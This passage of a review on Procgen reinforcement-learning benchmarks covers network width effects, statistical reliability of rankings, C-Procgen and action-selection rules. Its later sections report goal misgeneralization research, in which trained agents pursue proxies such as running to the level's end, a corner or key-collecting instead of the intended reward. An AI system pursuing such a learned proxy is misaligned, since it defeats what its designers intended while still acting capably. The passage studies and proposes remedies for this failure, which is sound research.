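| PPO | IMPALA, 4 × width, 80 × 80 pixels | – | 0.53 |
| PPO | Impoola, 2 × width, 64 × 64 pixels | – | about 0.57 |
| PPO | Impoola, 4 × width, 112 × 112 pixels | – | 0.67 |
| VSOP-3D+ | 16 frames, 3D convolutions, 2 × width | 0.64 | 0.70 |

The mean and the IQM differ by up to 0.06 in the rows that have both, so small differences between the columns aren't meaningful. Plain PPO with a wide IMPALA network scores about as well as PPG and IDAAC do with a narrow one. Not all of this is due to the network, because Trumpp and colleagues also used a different learning rate and lowered the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.99, and the 2020 competition had shown how much PPO gains from tuning. Still, most of the earlier papers measured success by a lead over default PPO, which is weak evidence that a method does something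 a larger and better-tuned network wouldn't.

The earlier methods may still help on a better network. Jesson and Jiang call their changes "largely orthogonal" to the existing methods, and therefore complementary, but say they never combined them with PPG or IDAAC. Their PPO result is a reason to doubt that the changes are complementary, since the network that helped VSOP did not improve PPO.

Separating the policy from the value function might still help, because averaging doesn't stop the value function's errors from affecting a shared network. Trumpp's two papers always use a shared network for both, so neither tests whether separation helps once averaging has removed most of the fully connected layer.

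Data augmentation probably overlaps more with averaging. DrAC's crop trains the network to ignore shifts, and averaging already makes it less sensitive to them. Shrinking the fully connected layer's output to 50 numbers is an example of such an overlap. It clearly helped IMPALA on new levels but helped Impoola only slightly, and only at the higher resolution. Neither of Trumpp's papers includes results for Impoola trained with augmentation.

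The most informative combination to test on Maze and Heist would be ExpGen with higher-resolution images. If its lead over PPO shrank at 112 × 112 pixels, part of the gain that Zisselman and colleagues attributed to exploration would have come from compensating for low image resolution.

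## What the reported gap measures, 2020–2026

Most of the rankings so far come from three to ten training runs per game, and many methods differ by only a few hundredths of normalized return. Runs of the same algorithm on the same game can end at quite different scores, because the network starts from random weights and the agent's actions are partly random. An average over a few runs is therefore an estimate that would change with a second set of runs.

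### Rankings from a handful of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much variation between training runs affects results on Atari 100k, where agents learn 26 Atari games from two to three hours of play each. They trained five published algorithms 100 times per game, whereas the original papers had used 5 to 20 runs. When they drew small sets of runs from the 100, the median scores varied so much that one published ranking was probably the wrong way round. Detecting a true improvement of 10% by comparing medians took about 100 runs per game. That figure doesn't carry over directly to Procgen, because agents on Atari 100k have barely begun to learn, which makes their scores unusually noisy.

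Agarwal's team recommended reporting a 95% confidence interval instead of a single number. To compute it, they resample each game's runs with replacement, keeping the number of runs the same, and calculate the overall score from the resampled runs. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. They also recommended the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, which later Procgen papers adopted.

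To compare two methods X and Y, they estimate the probability that a run of X beats a run of Y on a randomly chosen game. For a single game *m*, the estimate is

$$p_m=\frac{W_m+\tfrac{1}{2}\,T_m}{n_X\,n_Y}$$

Here *n_X* and *n_Y* are the numbers of runs of X and Y. When every run of X is paired with every run of Y in game *m*, X wins *W_m* pairs and ties *T_m*. The overall probability is the average of *p_m* over the games. If X's runs in one game score 6, 7 and 9, and Y's score 5, 7 and 8, X wins five of the nine pairs and ties one. The tie counts as half a win, so *p_m* is 5.5/9, or 0.61.

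Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability that one method beats another on Procgen, using ten runs per game obtained from the researchers who had made them. UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating prioritized level replay (PLR), although its reported mean score was about 11 points higher. Both results can hold because the probability doesn't reflect the size of each win, and two games supply more than half of UCB-DrAC's mean gain. PLR also came out ahead in Moon and colleagues' later rerun. Several other improvements claimed in Procgen papers had only a 50–70% probability of improvement.

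More runs remove only some of the error, because selecting the best results also inflates scores. The scores reported for SUNRISE, another Atari algorithm, were the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues made the same selection for an older algorithm, using a dummy setting that changed nothing, and this alone reproduced much of SUNRISE's lead. The "best" rows in the DrAC comparison involve a similar choice. A confidence interval computed from the chosen runs would not reveal this selection bias.

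### What a seed hides

Even a precise score gives little information about why an agent fails. If an agent solves 30% of new Heist levels, it could be failing the rest because of larger mazes, extra locks or unfamiliar artwork. Researchers can't vary these separately because they can choose only the seed, which sets all of them at once.

Kirk and colleagues' main criticism of benchmarks like Procgen is that experimenters can choose only the seeds. They can therefore vary only how many levels the agent trains on, whether one, a small set, or nearly all of them. The only meaningful test set is the full range of levels. To study one particular factor, someone would have to label the generated levels or take the generator apart.

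A benchmark with adjustable factors allows more specific tests than seeds alone. In an example from their survey, an agent trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range and should be harder. An agent may pass the first test and fail the second. With only seeds to vary, a researcher can't set up either test or easily check that a combination is new.

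Procgen researchers had run into this limit and worked around it by modifying individual games, each time to answer one question. Laskin and colleagues split CoinRun's visual themes between training and testing, and Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls of Maze.

Kirk and colleagues recommended keeping generators, which may be the only practical way to get enough variety in layouts, and combining them with factors that the researcher controls. They also doubted that any single score could measure generalization as a whole, since a method that helps with one kind of change may hurt with another. Results on Procgen fit this view, as cropping helped a great deal in BigFish and not at all in Jumper.

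### C-Procgen

C-Procgen is a modified version of the games that exposes these hidden factors as settings. The first description, *C-Procgen* (2023), reports more than 200 settings across the 16 games, including the player's speed, the size of the visible region, the rewards and the initial size of the fish in BigFish. Tan, Wang and Wang, in *Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (2024), put the number at over 100 and used the settings to study how PPO learns. They call each combination of settings a context. C-Procgen runs at about 710 frames per second, only slightly slower than the original's 750.

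They trained PPO on nine games for 25 million steps, with five runs each and the same mix of contexts as in easy mode. In Ninja, agents first did well on levels with one platform and the smallest gaps, and mastered levels with five platforms and the widest gaps only near the end. Agents progressed similarly from easy to hard levels in the other games, although the program chose contexts at random throughout. This supports the OpenAI team's earlier guess that a varied set of levels acts as a curriculum.

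The experiments also show how training wastes play. For most of the training in Ninja, the largest share of frames came from hard levels, while the training loss per frame was highest on levels of moderate difficulty. Tan and colleagues express the mismatch as a ratio:

$$E=\frac{\sum_c p_c\,l_c}{\max_c l_c}$$

Here *p_c* is the share of frames from context *c*, and *l_c* is the average loss per frame in that context. If 80% of frames come from hard levels with a loss of 0.1, and 20% from easier ones with a loss of 1.0, the ratio is 0.28. PLR tended to help more in games with a low ratio, presumably because it shifts play towards levels with a high loss. The evidence is a plot of eight games, so the relation is tentative.

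They then removed groups of contexts from training and tested the agents on them, which is close to the kind of experiment Kirk's team wanted. Agents often did well on the contexts left out of training. In CoinRun, however, removing one group stopped learning altogether, while removing another, probably the hardest, improved the overall score. Heist showed the same two effects. The choice of training levels can therefore matter as much as their number, but the standard protocol varies only the number.

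Leaper is the clearest example of a hidden factor. In easy mode, every level has the same number of road lanes as river lanes, from zero to three of each. Agents trained on these four contexts still had most of their loss on the easier ones after 25 million steps. When Tan and colleagues added six unequal combinations, the loss began to move towards the hardest context after about 2 million steps. Allowing all 16 combinations also sped up learning, but less than adding six did.

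The C-Procgen experiments included the extra combinations of level settings in training instead of holding them out, and all of them used unlimited levels, so there is no generalization gap to report. The paper also does not propose a standard test for C-Procgen. A researcher could use it to train Leaper agents on levels with equal numbers of road and water lanes and test them on levels with unequal numbers. A drop in score would show that the agents had not learned to handle the new lane combinations.

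### Sampled actions and most probable actions

In the September 2026 preprint *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, the independent researcher Abhisek Keshari examined how the agent chooses its actions during the test and how well an agent would do by choosing them at random, two details that Procgen papers seldom discuss.

At test time, an agent can draw an action according to its policy's probabilities (sampling) or always take the most probable one (greedy selection). The two rules produce nearly the same behaviour when the policy gives one action a probability of 0.99, but very different behaviour when the highest probability is 0.2.

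Keshari trained PPO on eight games in easy mode with 200 training levels and 8 million steps. There were six runs per game, three with the usual IMPALA network and three with a variant that also combines the outputs of its earlier blocks. Each finished agent played 384 episodes on the training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels, once under each rule. A policy that chose uniformly among the 15 actions then played the same levels. Its return is the random floor. The average returns on held-out levels were these:

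| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, agents that sampled their actions scored five times as much as random play. With greedy selection, the same networks scored about half as much as random play on the same levels, and did worse than it in all six runs. In FruitBot, greedy selection did better than sampling in all six runs. Therefore, no fixed correction can convert scores under one selection rule into scores under the other.

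A likely reason for the failure in Miner is that a greedy agent can get stuck. These networks have no memory and see only the current frame. If the most probable action moves the player into a wall, the screen stays the same, so the network gives the same probabilities and the agent repeats the action. An agent that samples its actions soon tries something else. Ghosh and colleagues describe the same problem in their argument about doors.

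A second possible reason is that greedy selection treats buttons with the same effect as separate actions. In Miner, three buttons move the player left. If the policy gives each of them a probability of 0.15 and gives "down" 0.25, it prefers left, with 0.45 in total, but greedy selection moves down. Keshari checked this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before taking the highest. This changed the choice on 38% of the steps in Miner and 73% in Heist, but the scores stayed below the floor in both games. Getting stuck is therefore the better explanation, although no experiment tested it directly.

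Equivalent buttons also inflate entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are that researchers often use to judge whether training has finished. An agent that is certain to go left but splits its probability evenly among three left buttons has an entropy of ln 3, about 1.1, rather than 0. Keshari found that the eight games have only 4 to 11 distinct actions, and that 32% to 66% of the measured entropy came from buttons that did the same thing. By the preprint's thresholds, raw entropy was high enough to suggest unfinished training in six games, but sampled agents clearly beat the floor in four of them.

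### Heist and the random floor

Heist gives a reward of 10 for solving a level and 0 otherwise, so a random policy with a mean return of 3.15 solves about 32% of the held-out levels. After 8 million steps, sampled PPO agents solved 29%. The difference is within the noise, and the agents showed no measurable skill on held-out levels.

Keshari also trained agents on three games for 25 million steps. In Heist, over 12 runs, the sampled agents averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the held-out levels:

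$$\text{GenGap}=6.94-3.00=3.94$$

The 3.94-point gap on Heist measures how much the agents learned about their 200 training levels. Random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out levels. The agents scored 3.40 points above random play on the levels they had trained on and 0.15 points below it on new ones. They showed no measurable transfer, although the 95% interval for the second difference, −0.73 to +0.44, doesn't rule out a slight benefit. Without the random-play scores, the gap would suggest that the agents had learned to play Heist and lost more than half of their skill on new levels.

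The floor also changes how to interpret comparisons between networks. In Heist, the gap was 4.47 for the IMPALA agents and 3.41 for the agents with the modified network, a statistically significant reduction of about a quarter. About a third of that reduction came from the modified network's lower score on training levels, and the held-out returns, 2.67 for IMPALA and 3.34 for the modified network, were on either side of the floor. A paper could still easily present the reduction as an improvement in generalization.

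The choice of test levels also affected this result. Procgen picks test levels at random, so each evaluation uses a different selection unless the experimenter fixes it. Keshari evaluated the same networks on three selections. The p-value for the difference in held-out return (the chance of a difference at least that large if the two networks were equally good) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold depended on the selection.

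Earlier Heist scores also look weaker beside the random-play floor of 3.15. In the table from Zisselman and colleagues, PPO, PPG, UCB-DrAC and IDAAC all scored between 2.4 and 3.5 on new levels. The comparison is approximate because the evaluation code differed, but none of the four clearly beats random play. ExpGen's 7.4 is far above any plausible floor.

Procgen's normalized return sets its zero at the score of a blind agent, which usually scores higher than random play. In CoinRun, the sampled agents scored 5.72, well above random play's 3.28 but only just above the blind agent's 5. Beating random play therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to use the screen. The advantage of random play's score is that anyone can measure it in a few minutes for both terms of the gap, with the same code and levels used for the agent.

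### Twelve codebases

Keshari also read the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 to see how they measured test scores. The projects include OpenAI's original experiments, RAD, UCB-DrAC, DAAC, PLR, EDE, VSOP-3D and Impoola. Eleven evaluate agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents, such as PPO. Nine do so without specifying it in the evaluation code, because sampling is the default or the test reuses the training code.

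Each project uses the same action-selection rule for its training and test scores, and sampling measures the policy that the algorithm trained, so the collapse on Miner under greedy selection doesn't cast doubt on the published PPO scores. But someone who switches to greedy selection, which is common in other areas of reinforcement learning, could get a very different gap from the same agent. Value-based agents have no action probabilities to sample from, so EDE takes the action with the highest estimated value and, 5% of the time, a random one. ExpGen takes exploratory actions at test time as part of its method, so its score also depends on the rule.

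The audit also found that six codebases compute the test score as a running average over recent episodes, collected while the agent is still training, whereas the other five evaluate a fixed agent. The running average covers several versions of the policy, so if the agent is still improving, it is probably a little lower than the final agent's score. Keshari did not measure how much this difference matters, and the audit covers only released code, so a paper's numbers may come from other scripts.

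PPG's released code does not evaluate agents on held-out levels, so every PPG score on those levels comes from someone else's rerun. Reruns give conflicting results in Climber, and the original code provides no reference score to settle the difference.

### How far to trust the preprint

The preprint has a single author and does not appear to have passed peer review yet. Its agents were weak, with a mean normalized return of 0.19 on held-out levels over eight games after 8 million steps. Standard PPO reaches about 0.33 over all 16 games after 25 million. Keshari left out the reward scaling that PPO normally uses on Procgen and ran 16 copies of the game in parallel instead of 64, and both choices may have slowed learning. Six runs per game, split between two networks, were too few to tell whether BigFish and BossFight agents beat the floor. Keshari also acknowledges planning the statistical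 tests after a first look at the results.

The choice between sampled and greedy actions matters most for weak agents. Agents that have trained for longer usually have stronger preferences, so the two rules should agree more often. In StarPilot, where the policies had the strongest preferences, they gave similar scores. In Heist, however, agents trained for 25 million steps still scored 6.94 on training levels with sampling but only 3.55 with greedy selection, the same as random play.

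Other results support the finding for Heist. The test curve in OpenAI's own easy-mode experiments ends near 2, and the published scores of several other methods are close to the floor. The audit is easy to check because it gives the exact file and line in each project. The argument for measuring a floor doesn't depend on any of the experiments, since it requires only subtracting one score from another.

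### Small gaps, large gaps and test return

Suppose four agents play a game like Heist, in which random play scores 3.0 on both sets of levels:

| Agent | Training | Test | Gap | Test minus floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 9.5 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| D | 6.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 0.1 |

B ranks first by gap because it plays at random on both the training and test levels. A has almost the same gap because it learned the game and plays nearly as well on new levels. C and D have the same gap, but C solves nearly twice as many new levels. Ranking by test return puts A first and C second, which is the order that matters if the goal is to play new levels.

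In Zisselman and colleagues' results for Heist, IDAAC has a gap of 1.0 and PPG has a gap of 4.6. IDAAC's gap is small because it scored only 4.5 on the training levels. On new levels, the two methods' scores differ by 0.7, and both are close to chance.

The gap can also grow while an agent gets better. These are the sampled returns in the three games that Keshari trained for longer:

| Game | Steps | Training | Test | Gap |
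|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8M | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 |
| StarPilot | 25M | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 8M | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 |
| FruitBot | 25M | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |
| Heist | 8M | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| Heist | 25M | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

The gap widened in all three games. In StarPilot, it widened even though the agents' test return rose by half. In FruitBot, test return fell while training return rose, which is ordinary overfitting. In Heist, test return stayed at the floor. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of these changes.

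Test return alone can't separate B from D in the first table. B never learned the game and might improve with more training, while D learned its training levels and needs a different method or more levels. The training score helps tell them apart, and so does the gap, once a comparison with the floor shows that the agent learned something to transfer.

Kirk and colleagues also support keeping the gap as a second number because reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings and a benchmark game is usually very unlike the task someone eventually has in mind. Someone who must predict from training how well an agent will do on new levels may prefer a slightly weaker agent with a small gap to a stronger one with a large gap. That preference makes sense when choosing between agents such as A and C, but it doesn't justify choosing B.

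## Procgen with the goal moved, 2021 onward

In the standard protocol, the same generator produces the training and test levels, so a feature that always appears next to the reward in training also appears next to it in testing. An agent can therefore do well on new levels by heading for that feature, without learning to look for the reward. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2021, gave four demonstrations of this in modified Procgen games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), presented at a machine-learning conference a year later, gave a fuller account.

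Langosco and colleagues made a small change to CoinRun. They kept the training levels, where the coin is next to a wall at the right-hand end, but altered the generator for the test so that it put the coin at a random place the player could reach. An agent that goes to the coin and one that goes to the end of the level earn the same reward in the training levels but not in the altered ones.

The agents trained in hard mode on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, using PPO and a network based on IMPALA. OpenAI's agents had needed a tenth as many levels to close the generalization gap in the most demanding games, so overfitting to particular levels is unlikely to explain the results.

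### What goal misgeneralization means

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one it trained on. They call the training reward the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioural objective. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts capably after the change. Their conference slides illustrate a capability failure with a version of CoinRun whose contrast has been altered.

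They consider goal misgeneralization the more dangerous failure, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach very bad states. CoinRun doesn't show this, since an agent that runs past the coin only misses 10 points. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a clearer case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in the right order, and it had learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that chose a wrong order, the agent kept following and scored far worse than random play.

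To make the definition precise, Langosco and colleagues borrowed a method that one of them, Laurent Orseau, had published in 2018. It asks which of two stories better explains the path τ that the agent took:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The term *p*_agt(τ) is the probability of the path τ if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, and *p*_dev(τ) is its probability if it comes from a device *d*, a rule that turns each observation into an action without pursuing a goal. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward function or device. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and *p*_agt(τ) is, on average, larger than *p*_dev(τ).

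Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20 × 20 grid. For a path that headed to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the agent story and 30 under the device story, so the path was millions of times as likely under the agent story. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, and the method gave the agent story a probability of about 7%. A script generated the paths to imitate each kind of behaviour, so this checks the arithmetic more than it tests real agents. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments, and in Procgen they judged the agents by watching them and counting outcomes.

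### Why good generalization comes first

Langosco and colleagues describe two conditions as necessary but not sufficient for this failure. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in the changed environment, and there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended reward in training but not in the test.

The goal misgeneralization experiments need varied training levels, so they build on earlier Procgen research. In the 2018 study, an agent trained on only 100 CoinRun levels solved 30% of new ones. If someone moved the coin in the test levels, most of that agent's failures would still come from pits and saws, and nobody could tell where it was heading. An agent must do well on the standard test before it can show goal misgeneralization, so a method that raises the standard score may turn a capability failure into a goal failure.

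The objective the agent learns then depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a proxy when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because the agent encounters it more often than the reward. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

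### CoinRun with the coin moved

On the altered levels, the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and obstacles. It collected the coin mainly when it happened to run or jump into it.

Accidental coins make the raw score hard to read, since the coin often lies on the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this base rate implies, so it may have reacted to the coin a little. Two later groups ran similar checks:

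- Shah and colleagues retrained the agent with a different algorithm and a memory module. It earned nearly the same reward whether the moved coin was visible or not.
- Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained agent with a program that only moved right, choosing at random between running, jumping and moving down-right. On 50,000 moved-coin levels, the program got the coin in 55.50% and the trained agent in 59.13%. Armstrong and colleagues think that the agent's lead of 3.63 points may come entirely from avoiding hazards.

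All three checks agree that a moved coin had little or no effect on where the agent went.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. A commenter on the 2021 post read its chart as showing that goal failures fell to about a third. He also noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share grew. He guessed that agents learn from a few random coins that running right isn't enough before they have the skill to do anything else, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

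### Corners, colours and keys

Maze normally places the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels with the cheese fixed in the upper right corner, then tested it on the original game. The agent went to the upper right corner and ignored the cheese.

They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. The agents did better on ordinary mazes as the region grew, but kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The corner no longer predicted the cheese's exact position in these levels, but going there still brought the mouse close to it.

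Another experiment removed position as a cue. In training, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, and the test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem (*n* = 102). Given the small sample, the true rate is probably between 81% and 94%. The agent therefore followed colour over shape. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because nothing in training showed whether the line's shape or its colour mattered. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization only on the assumption that the designer wanted lines. In the 2021 version, the agent was trained with a yellow gem and tested with a yellow star and a red gem, and it preferred the star.

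The preference for colour isn't general. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on their own 8 × 8 mazes, with goals in three colours and four shapes. When they tested the agents on pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training, shape usually mattered more than colour. The drawings, image size and set of objects all differed from those in Langosco and colleagues' maze, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. An experiment with one pair of objects is weak evidence of what such networks prefer in general.

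Keys and Chests is a variant of Heist. The agent picks up keys in a maze, uses one key to open each chest, and gets a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen.

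Here the proxy did not match the reward exactly, even in training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the proxy because it collected keys more often than it opened chests.

### The policy and the value function want different things checked

Langosco and colleagues also examined the policy and the value function separately in CoinRun. They showed the value function 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without the coin in view. Its predictions were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no clear difference at any stage. The value function overrated the end of the level, which resembles Raileanu and Fergus's earlier finding that value functions track the distance to the end.

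They next changed the wall at the end so that the agent could walk through it. The value function's predicted return was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. A policy that agreed with this prediction would have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The policy's behaviour fits the goal "move right", while the value function's predictions fit "get to the wall".

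The policy and value function learned different proxies, likely because training never required them to match beyond the wall. Every training episode ended at the coin, so pressing right was always good and no frame showed the other side of the wall. Sharing most of their network in this experiment didn't prevent the mismatch. Correcting the value function alone might therefore not correct the agent.

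### Two uses of the same games

The same 16 games now serve two kinds of test, which differ in more than the position of a coin:

| | Standard generalization test | Moved-goal test |
|---|---|---|
| Test levels | New seeds from the training generator | Seeds from a changed generator that separates the reward from its usual companion |
| What researchers measure | Return on new levels, and the gap | How often the agent reaches the proxy and misses the reward, compared with an agent that ignores the reward |
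| What counts as failure | Low return for any reason | Low return although the agent's skills are intact |
| What would fix it | More levels, or learning more from the same levels | Levels in which the reward and the proxy come apart, or other information about which one is meant |

Training on more levels of the same kind does not help when the goal is moved. Shah and colleagues gave their agents a pool of nearly 100 million ordinary CoinRun levels to train on, and the agents still ran past the coin. C-Procgen changes the generator's settings, but its experiments varied difficulty and layout and did not change the features that usually accompany the reward.

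Suppose an agent solves 97% of its training levels in CoinRun and 96% of new ones from the ordinary generator. Its returns, out of 10, are 9.7 and 9.6:

$$\text{GenGap}=9.7-9.6=0.1$$

By the standard protocol, this agent has nearly solved generalization. Suppose that on moved-coin levels it gets the coin 59.1% of the time, the rate Armstrong and colleagues measured, and dies or gets stuck as often as before. The table compares its results per 1,000 levels with those of an agent that has simply overfitted and solves 59.1% of ordinary new levels.

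| Agent and test | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable agent, ordinary new levels | 960 | 0 | 40 |
| Capable agent, moved coin | 591 | 369 | 40 |
| Overfitted agent, ordinary new levels | 591 | 0 | 409 |

The last two rows have the same return, 5.9. If the overfitted agent also scored 9.7 in training, both agents would have a gap of 3.8 points, despite failing for different reasons. More training levels or a better network would help the overfitted agent survive new levels. The capable agent already survives them, but it needs to learn that the coin is the goal.

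The program that only moved right would have scored 555, so at most a small part of the capable agent's 591 reflects any response to the coin. The score therefore doesn't mean that the agent goes for the coin in 59% of levels.

### Do the usual remedies correct the goal?

Most methods from mainstream Procgen research remain untested with the goal moved. No published experiment appears to have trained agents with RAD, DrAC, IDAAC or ExpGen on ordinary CoinRun and then moved the coin.

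Image augmentation may not help. Recolouring or shifting a training image leaves the coin beside the wall at the end of the level, so running right still earns the reward. An augmentation would have to move the coin relative to the level and adjust the actions to match, which amounts to generating the missing levels. Its designer would also have to know to vary the coin's position.

The closest test comes from a different game. In *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization* (2018), an agent had to jump over an obstacle and could succeed in training by memorizing where on the screen to jump. Tested on 1,265 variations of the task, it solved 36 without augmentation and up to 1,263 with it. Augmentation worked because it taught the agent to ignore absolute position. The paper points out that someone had to specify this invariance by hand. The reward kept the same meaning throughout, so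 the result concerns a misleading cue for action, not a misleading goal.

Langosco and colleagues mention a related idea, training a network to rely only on features that predict reward in the same way across several different environments. They did not test it, and it would need environments in which the link between the coin and the end of the level varies. If the coin is at the end in all of them, the coin and the end of the level predict the reward equally well, so nothing in the data favours the coin.

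Methods based on uncertainty have been tested more directly. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person when the models disagree. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried a version with one CoinRun agent that could ask for help at any step from a second agent trained on moved-coin levels. The first agent asked when its action probabilities showed that it was unsure, or when an anomaly detector flagged the image or the network's internal features as unusual.

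Even a little help raised the agent's score. But asking for it at random moments worked better than asking when the action probabilities indicated uncertainty, and about as well as using the anomaly detector. With the probability-based rules, the agent rarely asked as it passed the coin. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall and finding nothing there.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate network on moved-coin levels to decide when to ask for help. Given the game's images, this network asked 11.4% of the time with the coin in view and never without it. Given only the first agent's internal features, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. The agent's features therefore seem not to represent the coin at all, at least in the layer before the output. This weakens the case for LEEP and ExpGen as remedies for a wrong goal, since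 both depend on policies disagreeing in unfamiliar places. If no policy in the ensemble reacts to the coin, they will probably all run past it.

### Adding levels that separate the goals

Varying the coin's position in training is the remedy with the best evidence. In Shah and colleagues' replication, agents trained with the coin always at the end failed as before. The researchers then let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost part of the level and widened that part step by step. With coins spread over the rightmost 20%, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. These results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

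This kind of variety differs from that in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, where 2% of levels had coins placed anywhere and the rest were ordinary. Both kinds worked in CoinRun, though the Maze agents needed a large region before they stopped relying on the corner. Shah and colleagues warn that the hard part is guessing beforehand which features to vary. The Procgen researchers knew which ones to vary because they had built the proxy themselves.

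Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a method that would find such levels automatically when they are rare. Regret is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible return on a level θ:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

If the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes, an agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward on average, so training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct it. On the other 1% of mazes its regret is close to the maximum, so an adversary that picks training levels with high regret will pick those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret is close to optimal on any mix of levels, whereas a policy with nearly the highest average return can pursue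 a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner.

They tested this on three simplified grid versions of Maze and of Keys and Chests. With ordinary random sampling, agents in two of the games misgeneralized until about 10% of the training levels separated the goal from the proxy. In the third, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues' 2% figure for CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

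One regret-based method is a version of prioritized level replay, and another also makes small edits to the levels it keeps. In the corner game, both produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of levels separated the goals. Level selection is therefore the only family of mainstream remedies with evidence that it can correct a goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues report limits to the method. It can choose only levels it has already encountered or can create. If no training level separates the goals, replay cannot help, and editing helps only if it can produce such a level. In Keys and Chests, one regret-based method did worse than random sampling because it used the best score so far to estimate the best possible return, and this estimate was poor where chests were rare. The approach also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels.

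### ACE on CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, started from the opposite assumption, that the moved-coin levels are available but their rewards are not. Their algorithm, ACE, works like this on CoinRun:

1. An agent trains on ordinary levels with the coin at the end.
2. It explores 50 moved-coin levels, mostly moving right, and stores the images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward.
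3. ACE compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produces two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponds to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looks at an example image for each hypothesis and chooses the right one, which takes one bit of information.
5. The agent trains for 100,000 more steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

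A "prudent" version skips the person and trains on the average of the two hypotheses. These are the results on 50,000 moved-coin levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% |
| ACE, with a person's choice | 71.70% |

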